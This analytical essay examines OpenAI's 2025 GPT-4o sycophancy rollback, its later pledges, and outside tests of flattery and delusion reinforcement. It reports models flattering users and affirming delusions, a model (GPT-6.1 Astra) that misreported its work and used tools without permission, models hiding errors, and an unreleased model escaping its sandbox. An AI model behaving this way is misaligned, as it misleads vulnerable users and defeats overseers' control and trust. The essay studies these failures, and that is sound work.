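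That date may also be too late. Crouse mentions that in February, members of OpenAI's model behaviour team told The Verge they wanted to get rid of "empty praise" and make ChatGPT less of a "people pleaser". They were talking about a version older than GG. None of this measures how often any version flattered people, but Altman, the users and the company's specialists all described a fault that predated HH.

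Going back to GG that Monday morning was still a reasonable stopgap in an emergency. An older version would have been worse at maths and code and, if the February remarks are a guide, would also have flattered people. OpenAI may not have had a version to return to that wasn't sycophantic. But because GG was sycophantic too, the company still had to do something else about the problem after the rollback.

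### Did the flattery stop?

Neither of OpenAI's posts reports the obvious test, which would be to give HH, GG and an older version the same bad business plans and count how many each one praised. Outsiders could no longer run that comparison in ChatGPT once the company had withdrawn HH. On 8 May Steven Adler, who posts as sjadler, was still asking whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed".

After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart informally tested ChatGPT by asking whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea in a "philosophical or metaphorical sense", then said there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. Grok, a rival chatbot from Elon Musk's company, answered, "Nah, you're not a god". ChatGPT's answer was correct and rather gentle, but one question is weak evidence of how a model behaves, and CNN reported no answer from HH for comparison.

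The best data come from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The company scored each model's replies to conversations resembling real ChatGPT use for sycophancy, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common with the standard GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users.

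These results compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, not HH with GG, so they can't show how much the rollback helped. They do show that GPT-4o was flattering people far more than necessary three months after the rollback, since OpenAI could train a model that did so less than a third as often. It is unclear how much flattery remained, because OpenAI didn't explain what a score of 0.145 means. A 69 percent cut could take the rate from 30 percent of replies to about 9 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. OpenAI had also used this kind of score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the new model was in effect trained for the offline test.

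Outside tests support this. The Decoder reported on Spiral-Bench, a test by the developer Sam Paech of how strongly models reinforce delusional thinking. GPT-5 did best, with 87 points, and DeepSeek's R1 did worst, with 22.4. GPT-4o produced risky affirmations such as "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." These are close to what alarmed people in April, but GPT-4o wasn't unusually bad among the models tested, since Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored lower.

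For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using both the ordinary chat interface and the API, which developers' programs use to send requests to a model. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. But the results differed so much between the interface and the API that the researchers consider automated API testing insufficient for judging what ChatGPT's users experience. This makes the question about GG harder to settle with bulk testing, which people normally do through the API.

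### Crises under other versions

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet and that he should warn national security agencies. The reporters don't break down their total by date or model version, so readers can't tell from it how many crises happened under HH.

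However, HH can't account for everything they describe. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. The strange emails to Altman also began arriving in March. GG wasn't released until the end of that month, so some of this may predate GG too.

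HH was also in use for only about five days, while GG had already been the default for four weeks and then came back. Even if HH were five times as likely as GG to contribute to a crisis on any given day, and about the same number of people used each, HH would have contributed to fewer crises than GG did before HH was released. With GG's daily risk set at 1, HH's five days add up to 25 and GG's first four weeks to 28. Some of the people in the Times' cases also talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over weeks or months, which is longer than HH was in use.

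None of this shows that GG, or ChatGPT in general, caused the crises. With hundreds of millions of users, some people will fall ill while using a chatbot, just as some will while using email. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It took that sample after releasing GPT-5, the less validating model, and many of those people would presumably have been unwell whichever version they used. Someone who is becoming manic may also start using ChatGPT more, in which case the illness explains the long conversations.

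The transcripts are better evidence of cause than the count. If a man phones a security agency on ChatGPT's advice, the advice contributed to the call even if he was already unwell. But a reply can be harmful without being sycophantic. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and that fault alone might cause a model to fail a suicidal user.

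To estimate how much harm each version did, OpenAI would have needed to compare how often conversations showed signs of a crisis before, during and after HH. In the spring of 2025, the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and material exploiting children.

### An inquiry into the difference

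If GG was already too sycophantic, OpenAI investigated only part of the problem. Staff met at the company's San Francisco headquarters on the Monday of the rollback, and Nick Turley recalled thinking that they had to solve it "frickin' quickly". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams reviewed what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The reporters mention no similar review of GG.

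Starting with what changed is sensible, and engineers find most faults that way, but comparing HH with GG can reveal only the differences between them. If OpenAI had been training both versions on users' choices between pairs of replies, as people who worked on GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal, the comparison would not have shown it.

The short story example illustrates how much such an inquiry could miss. With no weight on users' preferences, the model would flatter 5 percent of the time. In the variant where users' choices already carried a weight of 0.25, it would flatter about 27 percent of the time before anyone added the thumbs reward and 55 percent after. Going back to the earlier version halves the flattery but leaves it more than five times as common as it would be with no weight on users' preferences. An inquiry into the thumbs reward would explain the rise from 27 to 55 percent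 but not the rise from 5 to 27.

OpenAI's explanation of 2 May also leaves a gap here. If Altman was right about the last couple of updates, the primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check" wasn't working very well in March either. The two statements are compatible only if "in check" meant that the flattery was limited rather than acceptable, and OpenAI didn't say in the post how much flattery it would accept.

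A narrow inquiry can still lead to a broad remedy, such as a release test for sycophancy, but the test would need a fixed limit, such as praising no more than one hopeless business plan in twenty. If OpenAI only required each update to be no more sycophantic than the last, an update as flattering as GG would pass, and so would later updates that were equally flattering. OpenAI would also have to be willing to withdraw GG if it failed the test.

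## What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery by rolling GPT-4o back to an earlier version, GG, but left its training methods and launch rules unchanged. Any change to those depended on the promises it made on 29 April and 2 May 2025. Even if OpenAI kept them all, some would do much more than others to prevent a repeat.

### Design, checks and advice

Safety engineers rank corrective actions by how little they depend on people doing the right thing every time. Design changes rank highest, followed by added checks and then advice. Suppose a hospital finds that a nurse has connected a patient to nitrogen instead of oxygen. It could put up a poster telling staff to read the labels, have a second nurse check every connection, or fit connectors that join only to the right gas, which will work even when both nurses are exhausted.

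After its first lens mix-up, the hospital that later repeated the mistake had relied entirely on remedies that staff had to remember.

In OpenAI's case, a design change means changing what training rewards. A check is a test or review before launch. Advice includes written rules, like the Model Spec's ban on sycophancy, and promises to take something more seriously. A check is stronger when a bad score stops a launch automatically. Otherwise, someone has to argue against a favourable A/B test, and managers can decide that other results outweigh the score.

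The ranking doesn't carry over perfectly to AI. The right connector makes the mistake physically impossible, whereas a new reward only makes flattery less likely and may have side effects. OpenAI would need good checks even if it trained its models much better.

In the table below, "partly kept" means public evidence suggests that OpenAI did some of what it promised. "Unsettled" means relevant evidence exists but is inconclusive.

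| Pledge | Kind of action | Public evidence to late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change training to reduce sycophancy (29 April) | Design | OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward | Kept |
| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in feedback (29 April) | Design | OpenAI said it had limited the power of user-feedback signals | Unsettled |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch (2 May) | Check | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorised actions | Partly kept |
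| Test for sycophancy before release (2 May) | Check | OpenAI tested GPT-5 and published the scores | Kept |
| Test models against the Model Spec more fully (2 May) | Check | OpenAI published a set of 596 test prompts in 2026 | Kept |
| Improve A/B tests (2 May) | Check | OpenAI measured sycophantic replies in GPT-5's early A/B tests | Kept |
| Add opt-in "alpha" testing in some cases (2 May) | Check | Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 | Partly kept |
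| Give hands-on testing more weight (2 May) | Advice | Researchers' concerns led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unsettled |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations (2 May) | Advice | OpenAI published safety cards for incremental updates in October 2026 | Partly kept |

Both design changes come from OpenAI's 29 April post, which was shorter and vaguer than its 2 May post but led to the strongest corrective action the company is known to have taken. In the 2 May post, which was more admired, OpenAI promised only checks and advice.

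### Testers, release notes and feedback

OpenAI meant the alpha phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch. This could catch problems that an A/B test misses, because volunteers can explain what is wrong with a reply instead of just clicking on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company collected feedback on real uses of that model from nearly 200 early-access partners. That is similar to an alpha test, but partners trying out a model for work are unlikely to discuss personal matters with it, such as a divorce. Volunteers from the general public would be more likely to, though they might also enjoy the flattery.

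It is much harder for an outsider to judge whether OpenAI has kept its pledge to give hands-on testers more weight, because managers weigh that evidence in private meetings. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns is encouraging, but they may have based those concerns on test scores rather than conversations with the model.

OpenAI's record on announcing updates is easier to see. In April 2025, it described the flattering update in a few phrases in its release notes. Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI had launched another model, GPT-4.1, earlier that month before publishing its safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety card for an October update to two existing models, and it covers mental health, hallucinations and deception, among other things. Later that month, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)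 for another incremental model, GPT-6.1 Terra. These cards contain far more than the April 2025 notes. But OpenAI promised to announce every update, "subtle" or not, and a few good examples don't show that it has.

Of OpenAI's pledges, the one on feedback is the most relevant to the causes of the flattery. OpenAI says it limited user-feedback signals, which would reduce the influence of short-term approval. To reward long-term satisfaction, it would also have to measure it, for example by asking people a month later whether ChatGPT's advice about leaving their job had turned out well.

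Users' immediate preferences also continued to play some part in training. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI's August launch announcement, describes a "router" that decides which version of GPT-5 should answer a message. OpenAI trains it continuously on several signals, including how often users prefer the responses. This is less risky than rewarding a model directly for approval, because the router doesn't write the replies. Still, if users prefer the more flattering of two models, the router could learn to send their messages to that one.

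OpenAI has also found a safer use for users' reactions. Its alignment blog describes AI judges that search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong. OpenAI says it doesn't treat mood as a "goal or optimization target", so the method can flag possible mistakes without teaching the model to please people. But it is poorly suited to finding flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered won't become unhappy. For example, a user who was told they should be proud of stopping their medication might leave the conversation happy.

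### How much less GPT-5 flattered

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. It also gave the model examples that would normally lead to too much agreement and taught it not to agree. In the business-plan example, this would mean rewarding candour directly instead of relying on other rewards to protect it.

The GPT-5 system card gives offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 without explaining them. OpenAI's announcement describes the same improvement as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent, so a score of 0.145 seems to mean that about one reply in seven was sycophantic on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. The rate in everyday use could be quite different.

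From a random sample of live replies in early A/B tests, OpenAI estimated that sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users, roughly in line with the 64 percent fall in the offline score. The live estimates are particularly valuable because OpenAI's A/B tests in April had lacked the right signals to show sycophancy. OpenAI could now see whether a model was flattering users as well as whether they liked it.

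These are large improvements, but OpenAI did the grading itself, and it had trained GPT-5 on a similar score. Training against a grader teaches a model to avoid the flattery that the grader detects, which may not be all of it.

The short story example shows how misleading that could be. In the version where users' choices and the thumbs reward together put flattery slightly ahead, 55 percent of the replies flatter. Suppose half of that flattery is blatant and half is subtle, and OpenAI adds a penalty of 0.2 for flattery, but its grader detects only the blatant kind. After training, blatant flattery falls from 27 percent of replies to 5 percent, while subtle flattery rises from 27 to 36. Flattery measured by the grader would fall by more than 80 percent, although total flattery fell only from 55 percent of replies to 41. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-5, but OpenAI's own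 figures couldn't rule it out.

In the announcement, OpenAI also admitted that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction, though it said that GPT-5's other gains made up for this. That is close to admitting that satisfaction can be a bad guide, which OpenAI had not quite done in May. It also introduced four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd) and said that all of them met or exceeded its "bar" for sycophancy. So by August 2025 OpenAI had some kind of pass mark, which is better than only checking whether each model flatters less than the last. It didn't publish the mark or say whether missing it would stop a release.

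OpenAI then widened its tests to cover mental health and emotional reliance, which had not been part of the release process in April. In October 2025, it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model and had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent.

By April 2026 these tests had become more realistic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used simulated users who continued the conversation and adapted to the model's answers, and it checked every reply instead of only the last. Testing a single reply would miss a model that at first responds well to someone who says they are being watched, then gradually comes to agree with them.

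OpenAI's 2026 system cards give sycophancy less prominence. GPT-5's card had a section on it with a table of results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has no heading for sycophancy in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, though it has several for deception and for obeying restrictions. The missing heading doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped testing, and Nick Turley has said that the company now measures sycophancy with every release. But readers could more easily check whether the improvement lasted if OpenAI reported the same score, on the same prompts, in every card.

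### An outside test

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, mostly by researchers at Princeton, is a useful check on OpenAI's figures because the company did not run the test or train GPT-5 on it. The researchers tested how ChatGPT behaves with someone who is losing touch with reality. They used 14 opening messages about topics such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and home-made physics. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, played the user for 20 turns.

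Research assistants copied the messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website by hand. They graded each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as overt praise or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

On the website, GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour, weighted by strength, was three times GPT-5's. This supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement. GPT-5 also timed its suggestions of outside help better. Both models made these suggestions about equally often, but GPT-4o's peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on and the user got worse.

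In one elaborate failure, during a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials and then a fake official denial to go with it.

GPT-5 still did badly in absolute terms. It averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. Because the paper mainly reports averages weighted by strength, that average could also reflect fewer but stronger instances. Either way, the result sounds much worse than OpenAI's figure of less than 6 percent.

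The two results are compatible because OpenAI scored replies to a fixed set of messages, while the Princeton team had a simulated believer press on for 20 turns. If each reply carried the risk that OpenAI measured offline, independently of the others, a 20-reply conversation would have a 96 percent chance of containing at least one sycophantic reply with GPT-4o and a 66 percent chance with the standard GPT-5. A reduction of almost two-thirds in the rate per reply would therefore reduce the chance per conversation by less than one-third. Real replies aren't independent, since a model that has already agreed with a delusion may be more likely to keep agreeing, but long conversations still matter because the people most at risk often have the longest ones.

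The study covered only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, left out ChatGPT's memory, and used another AI to play the user. The two human graders agreed only moderately (their scores had a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours). The result that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o seems fairly safe, since it held whichever grader the researchers used, but the exact rates are less trustworthy.

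The researchers also found that GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed within two months. In August 2025 it showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by early October the ratio was roughly the opposite. OpenAI released its update for people in distress on 3 October, which may well explain the change. If so, the update helped, but the change also shows that a careful outside test can be out of date before it is published.

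### The model OpenAI held back

None of these measurements shows that OpenAI would stop a launch because of how a model behaves. The best evidence on that came in September 2026, when the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. But it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from being lazy. She said this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont,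 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

This is evidence that OpenAI changed its practice. Sixteen months after promising to treat deception as a blocking concern, it gave up a planned release partly because of deception, even though the model had improved in a way customers would probably value.

However, the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with another HH. Users liked HH's fault, which is why the A/B test gave managers a reason to launch. People generally don't like learning that a model lied about what it did to their files. OpenAI also already had tests for deception and for obeying restrictions, so it may have had bad scores to cite. In April 2025 it had no score for sycophancy, only testers who felt that something was off.

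The hardest part of the pledge was to act on qualitative signals even when A/B results were good. Neither Pearl nor Beaumont reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had done well with trial users, or that OpenAI acted on testers' impressions alone. The published accounts don't establish a conflict between the two kinds of evidence. There may have been one, since trial users might enjoy a model that gets on with the job and not notice where it has overstepped.

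OpenAI could easily keep this promise without the public noticing. If it has dropped a flattering candidate model since April 2025 without announcing it, users would just have received a different model. One public case can therefore show that OpenAI sometimes blocks launches over behaviour, but not how often or for which faults.

OpenAI released a successor fairly soon. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision, and has a section on a fault OpenAI calls "blocker deception". Seven weeks is a short delay if it avoids a dishonest model, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI could not have spared a few days to investigate HH.

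### Reporting failures as a routine

In 2025 OpenAI explained the sycophancy failure after users had already discovered it. In September 2026 it began to report some failures under a standing procedure. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was developing a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents, which are cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The framework was to cover training, testing and public use. The Irish Times' *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026) reported that within about ten days OpenAI had disclosed six incidents under the framework, including cases of AI systems hiding their errors.

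Disclosure ranks low as a corrective action because it comes after the failure. It can still lead to stronger corrective actions, since outsiders can ask why the same kind of fault keeps appearing, and staff know that someone will read the explanation. But OpenAI decides what to disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these incidents and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". He would prefer to expand the laws.

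It is unclear whether a flattering chatbot would qualify for a report. HH clearly broke OpenAI's own rules, so it ought to count as misaligned. But sycophancy is a matter of degree, and every model flatters users sometimes. OpenAI would need to decide how much flattery counts as an incident, and that is harder than deciding whether fabricating data counts as one.

Two later documents suggest that OpenAI wants to investigate failures more systematically. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day that news of the Astra decision broke, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be modeled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines include a part on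 investigating misalignment incidents. If OpenAI applied the idea to flattery, it would have to explain why a thumbs-up reward was safe before training on it, instead of relying on tests of the finished model to reveal a problem.

The second document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, came out on 18 November 2026. It sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in closed-off environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them when staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. The document also covers incident response and disclosure. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This system of checks is much broader than the pledges of 2 May, but it mainly addresses powerful models that act on their own, not chatbots that tell people what they want to hear.

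### Why OpenAI changed

OpenAI may have made these changes because it learned from the sycophancy failure, but it was also under growing pressure from courts, governments and its more recent failures. The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, trained to be less sycophantic |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
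| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT for people in distress |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits allege that ChatGPT harmed users |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework on complying with new AI laws |
| June 2026 | 42 state attorneys general demand records |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses frontier training after a security incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI discloses six incidents and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
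| October 2026 | Eight US states sue OpenAI |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy before the Raines sued, so the lawsuits can't have prompted that training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* links GPT-5's improvement to a period of backlash that included major lawsuits, which is more plausible for the October version than for the original release. OpenAI's launch announcement attributed the work to the GPT-4o failure, and the timing fits. Public embarrassment probably contributed too, but it was part of the same failure.

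The lawsuits are a more plausible explanation for the October update, which came five weeks after the Raine case. But before that case, OpenAI had written in GPT-5's system card that it was consulting clinicians about emotional dependency and distress. The lawsuit may have made this existing work more urgent.

By autumn 2026 there were several other explanations for OpenAI's caution. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Six weeks later OpenAI withheld a model that exceeded its instructions. The sandbox escape seems a more direct cause of that decision than GPT-4o's sycophancy the year before. Beaumont also notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President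 Trump, while the whole industry was under pressure to slow down.

OpenAI also faced new laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If Johnston is right that US transparency laws don't cover incidents like the one on the German wiki, they didn't force OpenAI to disclose such cases, though the company may have hoped to discourage stricter laws by disclosing them voluntarily.

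The eight states sued too late to have influenced anything OpenAI did in September. Their lawsuit and the earlier demand from the attorneys general may have influenced what OpenAI did later, but nobody has published evidence of this.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, HH, so it can't have contributed to his death. The central allegations in his parents' lawsuit concern GPT-4o as OpenAI designed and launched it in May 2024. The seven suits filed in November 2025, four of them over suicides, allege that OpenAI rushed that launch and cut safety testing short. The eight states' allegation of sycophancy by design concerns the product as a whole.

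If the courts accept these allegations, that would support the view that OpenAI's problems with sycophancy began long before April 2025. It wouldn't establish that anyone ignored a clear warning about HH, or that the thumbs-up reward harmed a particular person. OpenAI could fix HH's specific faults, add a sycophancy test and honour every pledge in the table, and still face the accusation that it had built its product to keep people talking.

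## Did OpenAI change its aims or only its checks?

The lawsuits accuse OpenAI of building ChatGPT to keep people talking. If that is even partly true, better tests won't be enough to prevent flattery, because the pressure towards it comes from what the company counts as success. OpenAI may have reconsidered its aims after April 2025, or it may have kept them and checked its models more carefully.

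### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön defined organisational learning as detecting and correcting errors. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error while keeping its present policies and objectives. *Chris Argyris*, an online guide to his work, quotes their 1978 definition of double-loop learning, in which the correction involves "the modification of an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives".

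Their example of single-loop learning is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too hot, without anyone having to reconsider the temperature setting. *Single loop learning* quotes a later version in which Argyris imagines a thermostat that could ask why it had that setting and whether another would heat the room more economically, which would be double-loop learning.

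In their 1974 book, Argyris and Schön used the term "governing variables" for the things people try to keep within acceptable limits. A hospital manager might want short waits, few mistakes and a balanced budget, and improving one may worsen another. When something goes wrong, a single-loop learner looks for a better way to satisfy the same variables, while a double-loop learner also asks whether those variables are the right ones.

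Argyris and Schön also distinguished the theory people state, their "espoused theory", from the one their conduct reveals, their "theory-in-use". The guide gives the example of someone who rushes out of the office, saying a client has a crisis, when they were just bored with the paperwork. People may not know their own theory-in-use, so the gap doesn't have to involve lying. OpenAI's blog posts are evidence of its espoused theory. Its theory-in-use has to be inferred from what the company did when its aims conflicted.

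In *Double loop learning in organizations*, Argyris (1977) argued that people must be able to challenge an organisation's assumptions, norms and objectives openly. He found this rare, because people in difficult situations try to win, avoid embarrassment and leave awkward facts unstated. OpenAI was more open than that on 2 May 2025, when it volunteered that it had overruled its testers. But Argyris and his associates did most of the research behind these claims, so his distinction between single- and double-loop learning is more useful for sorting evidence than for predicting what a company will do. Double-loop learning also isn't always better, since an organisation with the right aims may only need to fix how it pursues them.

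### Which aims to examine

The distinction is hard to apply because people can describe the same change at several levels. OpenAI's new test for sycophancy is single-loop learning if you describe it as a better way of pursuing an old aim, which was to release models that are good for users. It is double-loop learning if you say that OpenAI used to want models that users like, and now also wants those models not to flatter them.

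Whether a company has changed its aims depends on how broadly those aims are described. Lowering a thermostat changes the aim if the aim was a target temperature, but only changes the strategy if the household always wanted to be comfortable without wasting money. Similarly, no company will ever seem to change an aim as broad as "make money", while every bug fix changes an aim if the aims are narrow enough.

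Naming the aims before looking at what changed avoids this problem. Two candidates are obvious because both figured in the decision to launch HH, the flattering April version. One is the rule for approving launches, which allowed OpenAI to release a model that had passed its safety tests and pleased trial users even if expert testers were uneasy. (This is strictly a policy, but Argyris and Schön's definition covers policies.) The other is OpenAI's use of user approval and return rates as measures of success.

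It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a change. The rule for approving releases has changed if bad behaviour can now block the release of a model that trial users like. The measures have changed if OpenAI no longer treats higher user approval or more frequent use as good in itself, or gives it much less weight, and sticks to this when it loses users as a result. Someone could dispute these criteria, but they are specific enough that evidence could show either a change or no change.

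### The case that OpenAI changed its aims

The argument for double-loop learning has four premises:

1. OpenAI recognised that it had relied on a false assumption, that good metrics are enough to justify a launch.
2. It rewrote its approval rule accordingly.
3. It recognised personal advice as a safety matter.
4. It later bore the cost of blocking a release.

If these are all true, OpenAI changed its norms in response to an error.

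In its post of 2 May, OpenAI drew two lessons about metrics. It wrote that it needed to be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing", but also that its testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". A company can respond to a blind spot by adding another metric and still assume that good metrics are enough as long as it has the right ones. The two lessons therefore lead to different behaviour the next time testers dislike something that nobody has measured.

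OpenAI changed its written approval rule by promising to block launches over behaviour even when A/B results looked good. It is less clear how far its practice changed. The Wall Street Journal, in the text that Low reproduced, reported that in December 2025 executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2. Despite the apparent similarity to the April GPT-4o update, this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its new rule, because the employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model and the Journal didn't say that they objected to its behaviour.

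The third premise has the best support. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether to break up with their boyfriend. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. Many users would presumably prefer an answer, so OpenAI was putting something ahead of their immediate approval. It also introduced break reminders during long sessions and worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for judging long conversations.

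In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's release notes, the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In Argyris and Schön's terms, OpenAI had started trying to keep a new variable within limits.

An example from autumn 2025 is more relevant to the fourth premise than the obvious one, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults were ones that customers tend to dislike anyway. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told investors that engagement with ChatGPT had cooled, and linked this to product decisions that reduced risky or harmful outputs. If she was right, OpenAI had given up some of the engagement that made HH look like a success.

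However, a finance chief explaining a slowdown to investors has an obvious reason to blame the company's scruples rather than its competitors, and Google's Gemini was gaining users at the time. A company can also lose some engagement by making a product safer and then try to win it back, so the loss alone doesn't show that the company decided it was acceptable.

The argument gives good reason to think that OpenAI changed its approval rule, but much less evidence on whether the company changed its measures of success.

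### The case that OpenAI kept its aims

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Neither of OpenAI's two explanations questions why user approval and return rates counted for so much.
2. OpenAI's later conduct reaffirmed both as measures of success.
3. A company that corrects an error but keeps the aims behind it has done only single-loop learning.

The first premise is true of return rates, since OpenAI did not discuss in either post whether more frequent use was a good sign. It is less true of user approval. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI was therefore questioning one kind of approval, though it didn't explain why it had relied so much on short-term feedback.

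By August, OpenAI had gone further than in its two posts from the spring. It wrote that it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for, instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it added. It also said it had "changed how we use feedback" since the rollback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

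But in the same August post, OpenAI said it also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. So it had publicly played down time spent and clicks while defending the return rate, the measure on which HH had stood out.

The second premise depends on what OpenAI did over the following year and a half, beginning three days after that post.

### GPT-4o returns

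On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

OpenAI reversed its decision within about a day. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records Altman's reply on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI also planned to give GPT-5 a warmer personality in response to the backlash.

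There were reasons besides popularity to bring GPT-4o back. Suddenly removing a chatbot may hurt people who have come to depend on it. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who made this point about people who rely on ChatGPT for life advice, and Platformer argued that AI companies should give users at least several months' notice. Altman called the sudden withdrawal a mistake. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he also acknowledged that many people "effectively use ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach". OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default, so most people continued to use the less flattering model.

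Altman said that GPT-4o's future would depend on usage, even though OpenAI had just measured it as more than twice as sycophantic as GPT-5. He could instead have made it depend on whether OpenAI could reduce the flattery, or on how the model's users were doing. The people who most wanted to keep GPT-4o probably included some of those most dependent on it, and judging the model by usage made their dependence a reason to keep it.

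### Code Orange and code red

According to the Journal, OpenAI declared a "code orange" in the spring of 2025 and devoted more resources to addressing sycophancy. In October it declared another, for nearly the opposite reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, report that Nick Turley told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. They also report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

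OpenAI could hit a target like that in more than one way. Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on an average of 3.5 days each. That makes 400 million daily users, so OpenAI needs another 20 million. It could attract 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or get its existing users to come back on 3.675 days instead of 3.5. The daily figure rises by the same amount either way, and also regardless of whether people come back because ChatGPT has improved at spreadsheets or because they no longer talk to anyone else.

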